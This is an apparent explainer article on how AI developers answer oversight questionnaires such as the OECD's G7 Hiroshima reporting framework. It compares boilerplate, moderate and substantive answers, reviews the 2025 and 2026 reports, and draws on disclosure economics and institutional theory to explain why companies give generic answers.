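# Boilerplate Answers in Questionnaire-Based AI Oversight

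## How written questions are used to oversee AI developers

An oversight questionnaire is a fixed set of questions or headings that an AI developer answers in writing so that outsiders can judge its conduct. Governments, international bodies, corporate customers and researchers use them. Some have numbered questions with boxes to fill in. Others are templates, such as a list of headings under which a company describes a new model.

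Overseers rely on written answers because developers hold most of the facts. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. It argues that officials cannot assess the risks of AI systems for themselves without comparable information. A written question is a substitute for an inspection that takes little effort to send and that the developer can answer without admitting inspectors, but the overseer sees only what the developer chose to write.

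### One question, from the overseer to the reader

Question 1c of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* is typical. It asks developers to describe how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development, and gives red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) as an example. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs this voluntary questionnaire for the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies.

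Whoever writes such a question needs to know what decision the answer will inform. A health ministry deciding whether its hospitals may use a model, for example, needs to know who tested that model, for what, and with what result. Question 1c does not specify a model, period or result, so a company can answer it truthfully by describing its testing in general. Other questions on the form can be answered with even less detail. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first round of answers to the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) form, attributes part of the missing detail to questions of the type "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by saying that it does X. In May, the OECD (2026) launched a second version, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which comes closer to addressing a specific decision by asking who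 has authority to deploy a model and what evidence that requires.

The staff who answer the questions need the test records, time, and permission to publish what they find. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* includes a blank Word copy to circulate between departments and an estimate of three to four hours for the whole form. The first version had 39 questions, which leaves five or six minutes for each. That is long enough to paste in an existing paragraph, but hardly long enough to find the person who led the red team, get the figures and clear them with a lawyer. In the same instructions, the OECD tells companies to leave out confidential or proprietary data, and a company may well decide that this includes its test results.

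The staff also need to know who they are writing for. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an OECD post by academics who interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, lists audiences ranging from regulators and business clients to job-seeking students. Several companies were unsure how much detail to give. An answer written for both regulators and job applicants will tend to be general.

Before submitting its answers, the developer ticks a box to confirm that they are accurate. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the secretariat then checks that the developer comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but it does not assess the substance of the answers.

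In the last step, someone reads the answer and ideally uses it to make a decision. Bogen and colleagues mention readers such as researchers, policymakers, and customers choosing between AI suppliers. Kolt and colleagues say government readers need the technical competence to understand a report, the legal authority to respond to it, independence, and the security to keep sensitive material safe. Even a capable reader depends on the people involved in the earlier steps. If every supplier on a shortlist writes that it "employs rigorous red-teaming", the phrase doesn't help a procurement officer choose between them.

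### The kinds of document

Four kinds of document carry most of these answers, alongside the multilateral questionnaire.

A *model card* is a structured document describing a model's uses, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google devised the format in the late 2010s. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a card for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, although the sections on bias and risk remain optional. Regulators were never the main audience for documents of this type, so an official who consults a model card is often reading something that one engineer wrote for another. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 proposals for documenting data, models and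 systems, and found that developers made up 61% of the intended audiences and compliance officers 13%.

A *system card* is a longer release document that reports a deployed system's tests, risks and safeguards. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet, not in the model alone. Developers use the labels loosely, and the 2025 release documents cited in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) include "model cards" from Google and xAI and "system cards" from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outside testers may contribute to these documents, but the developer edits them. OpenAI said in response to an oversight questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that it publishes agreed excerpts from testers' reports and has the final say on what goes into its system cards (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025).

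A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Companies promised such policies at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. According to Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, the Seoul commitments call for risk thresholds, an approach to mitigation, and the steps a company will follow if a model reaches a threshold. Much of a framework therefore describes what the developer will do in the future, and such statements are harder to call false than statements about what it has already done. If the wording is loose enough ("may consider", "as appropriate"), nobody can tell whether the developer has kept its promise.

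A *regulatory filing* is a document that the law requires a developer to publish or submit, such as technical documentation or an incident report. The EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both require developers to disclose safety risks, mainly for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Legal requirements can still be vague. Partnership on AI examined eight policy frameworks, most of them voluntary, and found little detail on the content or form of the required documents.

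| Document | Who asks | Who answers | Who reads | If an answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Repositories and users, mostly by convention | The developer of the model | Mainly other developers | No penalty specific to the card, unless a statute requires it |
| System card | Customers and researchers, mostly by convention | The developer that releases the system | Customers, researchers, officials | As for a model card |
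| Safety framework | Governments, through voluntary commitments or statute | Developers of the most capable models | Officials, researchers, the public | Loss of reputation if voluntary; the statute's penalty if required |
| Regulatory filing | A legislature or regulator | Developers within the law's scope | The regulator, sometimes the public | The statute's penalty |
| G7 questionnaire | The OECD, for the G7 | Any eligible organisation that volunteers | Customers, researchers, officials | The OECD may remove the organisation from its public list |

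Readers can't reliably tell a document's legal weight from its title. The same sentence about testing in a system card may be voluntary for one company and required by law for another, depending on where the company operates and how large its model is. General laws against misleading customers or investors can apply to any of these documents, but someone would first have to show that the sentence was specific enough to mislead.

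### Three answers to one question

*Boilerplate* is text that would fit equally well in another organisation's answer. The *substitution test* checks for it by replacing the developer's name with another's and seeing whether the answer still fits as well. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) uses a similar idea in a three-level scale for grading what UK-listed companies write about AI in their annual reports. Boilerplate is the lowest level. The next is the *moderate answer*, which names a particular risk or practice but gives no mechanism, measure, date or result. The highest is the *substantive answer*, which describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

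Suppose an overseer asks an invented developer, Larkmoor, "How do you test models before release?" A boilerplate answer would run:

> Larkmoor tests its models rigorously before release, using a range of internal and external methods, and addresses the issues it finds.

Any developer's name fits here. The reader cannot rule anything out, except perhaps that Larkmoor does no testing at all. A moderate answer is narrower:

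> Before release, outside security specialists red-team Larkmoor's models for their ability to help with cyberattacks.

This would be wrong about a developer that relies on its own staff, or that never tests for cyberattacks, so the reader has learned something. How hard the specialists tried and what they found remain unknown. A substantive answer fills those gaps:

> In the four weeks before we released Larkmoor 3 in May, six outside penetration testers tried to make it write working attack code for 50 known software flaws. The model wrote working code for nine. We retrained it and repeated the test, and it wrote working code for one. Our head of security, who can block a release, approved this one with a filter on requests for attack code.

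Larkmoor's answer would be false if another developer's name were put in it. It is not especially reassuring. A reader might object that Larkmoor repeated the test on the same 50 flaws after training against them, or ask why it went ahead with one attack still working. Readers of the boilerplate answer have no chance to make such objections.

The boundary between the lower two grades is less clear than the Larkmoor example suggests. Wolfia's *What AI risk assessments do you perform?* offers companies a ready-made reply for customers' security questionnaires, in which the assessments cover data exposure, model misuse, bias and availability, before launch and after material changes. A reader who went by vocabulary would probably grade the reply moderate, but it fails the substitution test by design because Wolfia wrote it for any company to adapt. Jaworski and Sutton's own example of a moderate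 passage, a remark that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance obligations, would also suit many companies. They concede that the boundary between moderate and substantive is subjective too. That boundary matters more to someone who has to act on the answer, because answers above it contain something to compare or check.

*Standardised wording*, meaning shared terms or formats that make answers comparable, differs from boilerplate. If every developer had to report "attacks attempted" and "attacks successful" under identical headings, the forms would look almost the same except for the numbers, which are the information the reader wants.

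### Reused, vague and false

Complaints about stock answers tend to conflate three faults that can occur separately: reuse, vagueness and falsehood.

Reuse is often harmless. If Larkmoor requires two named officers to approve any copying of its model weights (the files that contain the trained model) and logs each approval, it may send the same description of that rule to a regulator, a bank and a university, and again a year later if nothing has changed. The description is true, and it is enough for a reader who wants to know who can copy the weights. Rewriting it for each recipient would add work and might introduce errors. Even text that two companies share can be sound. If both hire the same outside laboratory, both may paste in its description of the test, and the reader then needs only the two sets of results. The substitution test would flag the shared description, which is a reason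 to look further before finding fault.

An original answer can still be uninformative. Perhaps no other developer has ever written "We treat each launch as a promise to people we will never meet," so software that searches for copied text would not flag it, but the sentence contains no information about testing.

Vagueness is also different from falsehood. "We conduct additional testing where appropriate" is almost impossible to falsify, because the company decides what is appropriate. Suppose that Larkmoor really used two penetration testers for four days, not the six testers for four weeks described in its substantive answer. The answer would still pass the substitution test and earn the top grade, because both measures concern only the form of the text. Only *verification*, checking an answer against other evidence, would expose the false figures. Overseers who reward detail without checking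 it give developers a reason to invent details.

### The charge against templated oversight, and the reply

One criticism of oversight by template is *hollowing out*, in which answers remain complete and punctual but become less informative about what the developer does. A similar problem has arisen under Britain's corporate governance code, which allows companies to depart from its provisions if they explain why. The FRC (2026), the regulator responsible for the code, acknowledges that investors and advisers have come to regard departures with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would suit their shareholders better. The result, in its view, is boilerplate that reveals little about how a company is run. AI developers could likewise stop giving specific answers if one that admits to nine successful attacks is judged more harshly than competitors that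 report "rigorous testing".

However, the charge requires evidence of a decline, and a low level of detail is not enough to show one. Jaworski and Sutton found that 41.2% of the annual reports published in 2025 mentioned AI as a risk and only 4.3% did so substantively. But among reports that mention AI risk, the substantive share has held at about a tenth since 2023, while the number of such reports has grown rapidly. Investors have to read many other pages for each useful one, but the average page has not become emptier. Most of these companies also use AI rather than build it, so the figures apply to AI developers only by analogy.

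The opposing view is that *convergence*, the growing similarity between different developers' disclosures, is a sign of a maturing practice. Engineers who settle on the same sensible test will describe it in the same words. The OECD (2025) read the first G7 answers as evidence that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risk. Bogen and colleagues complain about generality, but think public reporting can help companies agree on terms, definitions and evaluations. The academics who interviewed participants want a shared glossary because companies use words such as "safety" and "robustness" differently. Partnership on AI wants standard documents so that readers can compare models from different countries.

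Both sides can accept that developers' answers will grow more alike, so similarity alone cannot show whether practice is maturing or oversight is losing substance. If practice is maturing, answers should include more results, dates and named controls as their wording converges, and outside checks should tend to confirm them. If oversight is losing substance, shared phrases should replace those details.

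## What came back from the G7 questionnaire

In the first round of the G7 questionnaire, every participant got the same 39 questions, and the OECD published the replies in full. The replies show how often developers report results, dates and named controls when an overseer asks. At the launch in February 2025, the head of the OECD (2025) said it was committed to "comparable reporting", so it is fair to judge the replies by whether readers can compare them.

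### Origin and design

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That December their digital ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks, reporting publicly on a system's limits, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The code had no monitoring mechanism, and in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to develop one. According to the British government's page *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024, and the OECD then began streamlining the text.

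The final version lost some of the draft's detail. The draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), had separate boxes for the metrics a developer uses to measure risk, the limitations of its quantitative evaluations, and the checkpoints at which it runs them. The final version drops the question about checkpoints and covers metrics and limitations in half a sentence ("and if yes, with what caveats"), in a box that also covers incident reporting and rewards for people who disclose flaws. Other edits improved the questionnaire. For example, the draft had yes and no boxes for whether testing informs action on risks, while the final version asks how it does.

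The 39 questions fall into seven sections: risk identification and evaluation (eight questions), risk management and information security (eight), transparency reporting (five), governance and incident management (eight), labelling of AI-generated content (two), safety research (four), and benefits to society (four). Eighteen open with a yes-or-no question, although several of these include the follow-up "If so, how?".

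Participation is voluntary, but the OECD may ask a participant for supporting information, which it will not publish. It may also remove a company from its list if the company goes more than a year without reporting or acts in a way that contradicts its report. The OECD does not check the substance of reports, so it would probably learn of a contradiction only if someone else found it.

### What Bogen and colleagues found

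In January 2026, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology published a study by Bogen and colleagues. The researchers read the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people, and interviewed some of the form's designers, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and about half of the respondents knew of the form but not in detail. The survey is therefore better evidence about awareness of the form than about the quality of the answers, for which the reports are the best evidence. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, are donors to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. However, some of the study's sharpest criticism is of large developers.

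The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. The appendix by Bogen and colleagues shows that half were 17 pages or shorter. Microsoft submitted the longest, and Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, submitted the shortest. OpenAI wrote 30 pages, Google 28 and Anthropic 10. Length is a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital's report was the second longest, at 43 pages, though the company marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

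About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links to outside pages. Some used links to add detail to their answers, and others used them instead of answering. Links that replace answers are a problem for anyone tracking a company over time, because the company can rewrite or delete the page. About a third of the reports also referred back to their own earlier answers, partly because the form's questions overlap. Questions 1e and 1f both cover channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and 4e and 4f both cover sharing information on incidents.

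The answers were even harder to compare because the companies were sometimes describing different things. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a model. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). So when two companies answered the same question about testing, one might be describing a new model and the other a product it had bought.

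Companies gave general answers to the "Does your organization do X?" questions. On privacy, for example, they tended to write that they had policies but say little about how they obscure personal details in training data or stop a model from revealing what users have typed. They said even less about who is responsible for managing risks.

Most organisations also did not distinguish measures in place from those they were planning or piloting. A hospital that reads "our approach includes continuous monitoring", for instance, cannot tell whether anyone is monitoring the product it is about to buy. Companies described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but seldom gave figures such as error rates or benchmark scores. Most such answers would count as moderate. None of this shows that any answer was false, as the researchers did not set out to check the answers against companies' records.

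They suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and instead direct readers to documents they control. Some developers of the most capable models wrote at length about governance but stayed vague about how their policies work in practice, while others gave short, uniform answers with links. Smaller organisations tended to answer in the questionnaire itself, often with detail on testing but little on governance, and some included promotional material.

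The evidence for this suggestion is limited. Only a handful of the 24 organisations build the most capable models, and Microsoft, a well-known company, wrote the most. Large companies also have more existing documents to link to, so they would probably use more links even if they had nothing to hide. Whatever the motive, readers learn less from the form when a company leaves out information it could have given.

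### The OECD's reading

The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 submissions, *How are AI developers managing risks* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), was more favourable. The OECD's summary of it, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes companies that combine numerical metrics with expert judgement, and developers of highly capable models who have set capability thresholds for extra safeguards. It says larger technology firms have more advanced ways of evaluating risk, but also that few companies had adopted technical tools such as watermarks for AI-generated content.

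The two studies covered mostly the same reports, but the OECD summarised the practices that companies described, while Bogen and colleagues asked how much a reader could learn or verify. A large firm may well have better practices than a small one and still describe them less precisely. But a well-staffed policy team can also make ordinary practices sound advanced, and neither study could rule that out from the text alone. The OECD also runs the questionnaire and wants more organisations to join, which gives it some reason to interpret the reports favourably.

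Several participants told the OECD that filling in the form had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. They could also compare themselves with their peers. A company could gain all this and still publish a bland report, so these benefits give companies a reason to take part but are little evidence of whether overseers get what they need. The participants had also volunteered, so they may have been the organisations most likely to benefit.

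University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 participants, mostly Japanese companies plus four American ones, and proposed a system for scoring or ranking the reports. The participants objected strongly. According to the OECD, they argued that ranking could penalise honesty and put companies off taking part. The objection is serious, but Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with strong practices gains little reputation from reporting them if outsiders cannot tell strong practices from weak ones. A ranking that rewarded companies for disclosing failures might meet both concerns, but someone would have to read the reports closely to produce it.

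### Three answers to question 1c

The published reports show how much replies to the same question can differ, even one as simple as 1c, which asks about testing before a model leaves development.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a single sentence here, which begins "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub". The hub is part of Anthropic's website. More than 30 of the company's 39 answers consist only of directions like this. No other developer could use the sentence, so it isn't boilerplate, and the hub may well contain more than competitors' answers do. But a reader who wants to compare developers has to leave the form for almost every question, and may find that the hub has changed since April 2025.

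Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives around 400 words to the same question. Google says it evaluates models for risks such as self-proliferation (spreading copies of themselves), offensive cybersecurity, harm to children and persuasion. It names two internal red teams and describes training AI agents to look for weaknesses in other AI systems. Most other developers could not truthfully give these details, but any of them could write "Multi-layered red-teaming plays a critical role in our approach". The answer includes no test results or information about how much testing any particular model received. Google's most concrete information about outside testing is under question 1f, where it says that external groups, including a government body, designed their own tests of its Gemini 1.5 model, with some working full-time and others one or two days a week.

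OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) opens its answer with the boilerplate "OpenAI employs rigorous red-teaming processes", but the answer then becomes the most specific of the three. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages, came from 29 countries and had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo, that examined its o1 model. These figures give only the size of the effort, and OpenAI refers readers to its system cards for the testers' findings.

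An overseer could use OpenAI's answer to ask a competitor how many outside testers it employed, or Google's to ask whether a competitor tests for persuasion. Question 1c does not ask for results, and none of the three companies included any in the answer box, so their answers would not help much with a decision about a particular product.

All three companies answered "yes" to question 1d, on whether they use incident reports to identify risks. The form left no room for detail there, but Google used a comment box at the end of the section to explain how it collects and responds to user feedback. Asked in question 2b how testing informs action on risks, Anthropic referred readers to the same part of its hub as in 1c, and Google repeated two sentences from its 1c answer almost word for word. OpenAI wrote that findings often lead to measures such as retraining. None of the companies described,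 on the form, an occasion when a test result changed or delayed a release.

### Recommendations and the second version

Bogen and colleagues recommend separate guidance for developers and deployers, and for large and small organisations. They want a mix of structured and open questions, some quantitative measures, and short examples of good answers. They also suggest sub-questions, such as who can decide in a high-risk situation, whether the safety team is independent of the product team, and what the board oversees. They want companies to answer on the form itself, even by pasting in existing text, and to explain what any link contains. Companies would also distinguish current measures from planned ones, and state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, when, and what the audit found. To encourage companies to make the effort, the researchers propose that governments and large customers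 count a meaningful report in a supplier's favour.

The OECD launched Version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. In its announcement, the OECD (2026) stresses wider participation, particularly by small and medium-sized companies. Respondents now state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI, and each question shows which roles it is for. Many questions begin with boxes to tick and then ask for a written explanation. The table compares some of the main questions.

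| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining risks | How the organisation defines or classifies risks (1a) | Boxes, then a required account of the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable" | Asks for a decision rule, though a company without formal thresholds may describe its process |
| Testing | A description of testing before a model moves beyond development (1c) | Boxes for 17 practices, then a required account of who may approve deployment and on what evidence | Easier to compare, but with no separate request to describe the tests |
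| Incident reports | Whether the organisation uses them, yes or no (1d) | How reports change risk assessments and trigger corrective action | "Yes" is no longer an answer |
| Metrics | Whether the organisation uses them, and with what caveats (1e) | A field for tools or metrics after most questions | More named metrics, but not necessarily scores |
| Managing risks | What steps the organisation takes (2a) | A table covering six stages of a system's life, then how often and why the organisation reviews its practices | Ties practices to stages |
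| Secure testing | When and how testing takes place in secure environments (2c) | Boxes for 15 safeguards, then the team responsible | Makes omissions easier to spot |
| Governance | How risk management fits into governance (4a) | Boxes for the board and other bodies, then which of them advise, decide and have final accountability | Identifies who is accountable |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | What mechanisms exist (5a) | Boxes, then an invitation to note any that are planned, in testing or limited to some products | Separates plans from practice |
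| AI agents | No question | Boxes for controls on systems that act autonomously, including "Not currently implemented" | Lets a company admit a gap |

These changes match several of the recommendations, especially on roles, decision-making and board oversight. The boxes also give companies standardised wording, which makes it much quicker to find every developer that reports using outside red teams.

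However, a ticked box is still a claim that a company does X, and the follow-up questions do not always go further. A company can tick "Independent third-party red teaming" without naming the tester, the date or the findings. It can answer the written question beneath, about what evidence it requires before deployment, with a general rule instead of the evidence for its latest release. Another question asks whether and where the company publishes summaries of its red-teaming results. The results therefore remain in documents that the developer writes and can revise, much as in the first round. Larkmoor, the invented developer, could complete the sections on risk and transparency without mentioning its nine successful attacks.

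Bogen and colleagues had warned that asking for too much detail could deter smaller companies, and suggested a separate "HAIP-lite" form so that the main one could stay as demanding. The OECD chose a single form with role labels. This keeps all the reports in one place, but the same questions have to suit both a start-up that uses someone else's model and a company that trains its own.

### The 2026 reports

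The OECD asked companies to submit reports on the new form by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next review. Its public table shows 31 reports published on 2 October and four more by 19 November, compared with 25 in all of 2025. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first year reported again, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, is among the newcomers. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI both pledged in May to submit reports, but neither had a 2026 report in the table by 19 November.

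The OECD has widened participation. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had no participants the year before. They include reports from RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Jus Mundi, a legal research company. Such organisations can usefully describe how they deploy AI, but their reports will not help someone choose between the developers of the most capable models.

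The questionnaire's change of format makes it harder to show whether answers have become more or less informative since 2025. If a company that described its red-teaming in a paragraph now ticks a box, that may be because the question changed, not because the company has become less candid. A fairer comparison would use written answers to questions that changed little, such as how a company protects privacy or trains its staff in risk management.

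## Why developers give reusable answers

A company may give a generic answer because it has nothing to report, or because it has plenty to report but nobody had time to write it up. A shorter form would help only in the second case, so an overseer needs some idea of the cause before choosing a remedy. The answer often contains clues to the cause, though none is conclusive.

### Six causes and their signs

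Developers most often reuse answers to save work. A developer that sells internationally responds to customers' security questionnaires, voluntary codes and statutory filing requirements, many of which cover the same topics under different headings. The *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in the documents it examined, 97 of them for information on how to use a model. Partnership on AI compared eight policy frameworks and found few outright conflicts, but warned that inconsistencies could arise as governments added detail. Companies therefore mostly faced repetition, which they could handle quickly by pasting text. The sign of pasted text is an answer that fits a neighbouring question better than the one on the form. The answer may be accurate and even detailed, but use another regime's vocabulary (such as "high-risk AI system", a category in EU law, in a reply to an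 American hospital) or describe a model that the company has since replaced.

Fear of liability instead produces *discretionary language*, phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" that leave the developer free to act or not. It tends to appear where an answer discusses harms or promises. American courts often dismiss investors' lawsuits over vague corporate optimism, which they call "puffery", so a company's lawyers may remove figures that its engineers supplied. This explanation is more likely if the company gives precise details elsewhere, such as its launch date and the number of languages its model supports, but says only that it "may conduct further evaluation as appropriate". It is more likely still if the missing figures appear in a technical paper by the same company.

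If a developer is protecting trade secrets, the gaps in its answers should be about things a competitor could copy. The *AI Transparency Atlas* points out that detailed documents can expose training methods, data sources and model designs. Larkmoor might reasonably refuse to say what data it trained on, but a competitor would gain little from knowing how many outside testers it hired. Test results are harder to classify, because a list of attacks that still work would help attackers, while the attacks' overall success rate would mostly embarrass the company. A company with a real secret can also usually say what it is withholding, for example "we do not publish the sources of our training data".

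In many companies, nobody knows the whole answer. According to the *AI Transparency Atlas*, engineers concentrate on performance, safety teams on risk and communications staff on external messages, and the facts end up in separate internal wikis and reports. Some participants told the OECD that its form had clarified who was responsible for what, which suggests the same problem. Answers from such a company are uneven. They may be precise about security, because the security team wrote that part, but general about testing. Two answers may give different figures for the same test.

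Sometimes a company has no better answer because the practice is immature. Partnership on AI found no consensus on the best ways to manage AI risks, and a company cannot report results from tests that don't yet exist. Answers given for this reason tend to contain plans, principles and references to outside standards, but no dated results. The 100 Hugging Face model cards in the *AI Transparency Atlas* fit this explanation. More than 90% covered architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics, which engineers have long known how to report, while about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. But fear of liability would produce much the same pattern, because admissions about safety are also the most damaging.

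The last possible reason is that the question itself invites general answers, as many questions on the G7 form did. An overseer can't tell this from one company's answer and has to compare several. If nearly all the companies answer one question in general terms and the next one specifically, the first question is probably at fault. This is worth ruling out before suspecting anyone's motives.

An overseer who is still unsure why a developer gave a boilerplate answer can ask for one figure in confidence, such as how many attempted attacks succeeded against the latest model. A company that sends the figure the same afternoon probably left it out of its answer because of cost, secrecy or legal advice. A three-week delay and two conflicting versions suggest that the company's records are scattered. If nothing arrives, the figure may not exist, although a cautious lawyer may also have refused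 to share it even in confidence.

### Why silence should be bad news, and often isn't

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that companies with good results will publish them without being asked.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. Buyers assume the lowest number that the statement allows, so the seller does best by giving the true number.

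The same reasoning works with many sellers. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains that the seller with the best product discloses, so buyers infer that anyone who stays silent has something worse. The second-best seller then has a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. Economists call this "unravelling". *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) applies it to a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator. The firm can conceal data or report it vaguely but cannot misreport it. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can detect any withholding, the regulator's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the firm's best response is to reveal everything.

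Grossman treats a vague statement as a list of the qualities that the product might have, so a statement that covers every possible quality is equivalent to silence. Boilerplate such as "Larkmoor tests its models rigorously" comes close to that. On this view, a reader should assume that Larkmoor's testing is as poor as the sentence permits, and Larkmoor, expecting this, should publish its results.

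Developers often don't, because the argument depends on several premises that fail in AI oversight.

- **Readers can check the claims.** Grossman excludes statements such as "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because nobody can say what "best" means. "Rigorous" has the same problem. Even a precise claim about the number of successful attacks is hard to check without access to the records. Grossman's remedy for hidden quality is a warranty against something buyers can see, such as a car breaking down. That works less well for rare, severe failures, where a developer could offer a worthless guarantee for years before anyone found out.
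- **Disclosure costs nothing.** Suppose instead that each apple is worth $1, every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, and a label costs $10. Sellers with more than 20 apples will still label their boxes. Those with fewer will not, and buyers will pay $10 for an unlabelled box, the average value of its contents. If a label cost more than $50, nobody would buy one, and a full box would look the same as an empty one.
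- **Readers notice what is missing.** Li, Peitz and Zhao model a monopolist whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient. The firm is more likely to advertise the facts if more consumers already know about the ingredient. A procurement officer who has never heard of red-teaming will not mark a supplier down for leaving out the results.
- **Readers know that the company has the information.** If Larkmoor might never have run a test, its silence about the result could be innocent. A company with a bad result can then hide among companies with no result.
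- **Everyone agrees on what counts as good news.** When a firm is unsure what its audience wants, silence can be the safest choice, as CLS Blue Sky Blog notes. A high score on a hacking test might attract investors and alarm a regulator, and both may read the same public answer.

An overseer should therefore be wary of treating every generic answer as an admission of fault. Suspicion is most justified when the question asks for a figure that any competent developer would have, the figure fits on one line, and several competitors have given theirs.

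### When a specific answer pays

A simple model puts these obstacles on one scale. Suppose that a generic answer costs a company nothing and earns it nothing. A specific answer then pays if

r × b > c + p × L

where r is the chance that a reader notices the detail and rewards it, b is the value of the reward, c is the cost of producing the answer, p is the chance that someone later contradicts it, and L is the loss if that happens.

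Suppose Larkmoor is bidding for a contract worth $200,000 in profit. Finding the test records and clearing them with a lawyer would cost $10,000. Larkmoor estimates a 2% chance that the detailed answer is later contradicted, perhaps by a researcher who gets a different result, and expects to lose $1,000,000 if that happens. The expected cost of giving detail is therefore $10,000 plus $20,000, so r must exceed $30,000 ÷ $200,000, or 15%. If fewer than about one buyer in seven would choose Larkmoor because of the detail, boilerplate is the better business decision. The numbers are invented, but changing them shows which remedies would matter to a company in this position.

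| Change | Specific answer pays if r exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Cost of the answer halves to $5,000 | 12.5% |
| Larkmoor uses the answer in ten bids and spreads the cost | 10.5% |
| Readers who notice a generic answer take away $100,000 of other business | 10% |
| Chance of contradiction doubles to 4% | 25% |
| Reward falls to $50,000 | 60% |
| Reward falls to $25,000 | No value of r is enough |

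Simplifying the form does little for Larkmoor, because two-thirds of its expected cost comes from the risk of contradiction. It would do more for a firm with little to lose in court. A specific answer is more attractive if it can be reused, since Larkmoor pays for the research only once. The causes also affect different terms in the model. Scattered records raise c, and immature practice raises it much further, because the company has to develop and run a test before it can describe one. Fear of liability raises p × L. A badly aimed question lowers r, because nobody is looking for the detail.

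The model leaves out the possibility that r and p rise together, since the readers most likely to reward detail are also the most likely to find mistakes in it. The same calculation also applies to a company that invents its results. Such a company saves nearly all of c, so it needs an r of only about 10% at the same 2% risk. Honest answers have the advantage only if false ones are much more likely to be discovered, which depends on audits and penalties.

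### Answers as ceremony

Sociologists have a less calculating explanation, in which organisations adopt policies and write reports mainly because respectable organisations are supposed to have them.

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that offices, programmes and procedures bring an organisation legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival whether or not they help with the work. General rules rarely fit particular jobs, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Organisations therefore "decouple" their formal structure from their work. They keep the approved structure on paper, let staff work as circumstances require, and make their goals vague and their inspections ceremonial. In the paper's example, hospitals report that they treat patients and try to ignore cure rates. Organisations in the same industry end up with similar formal structures but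 different practices. Applied to AI, the theory would predict answers that list many committees and policies but few results.

Their article is theoretical, and its evidence comes from earlier field studies that had found large gaps between rules and practice, plus examples from schools, hospitals and firms. They expect decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, which limits how far a carmaker can rely on ceremony. AI developers are a mixed case, because a customer can soon tell whether a coding assistant works but cannot see whether red-teaming has made a rare disaster less likely. The main objection is that a gap between what a developer writes and what it does has to be shown in each case, and a generic answer is weak evidence of one. Formal structures can also gain real influence, for example when a safety committee set up for appearances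 includes someone who insists on delaying a launch.

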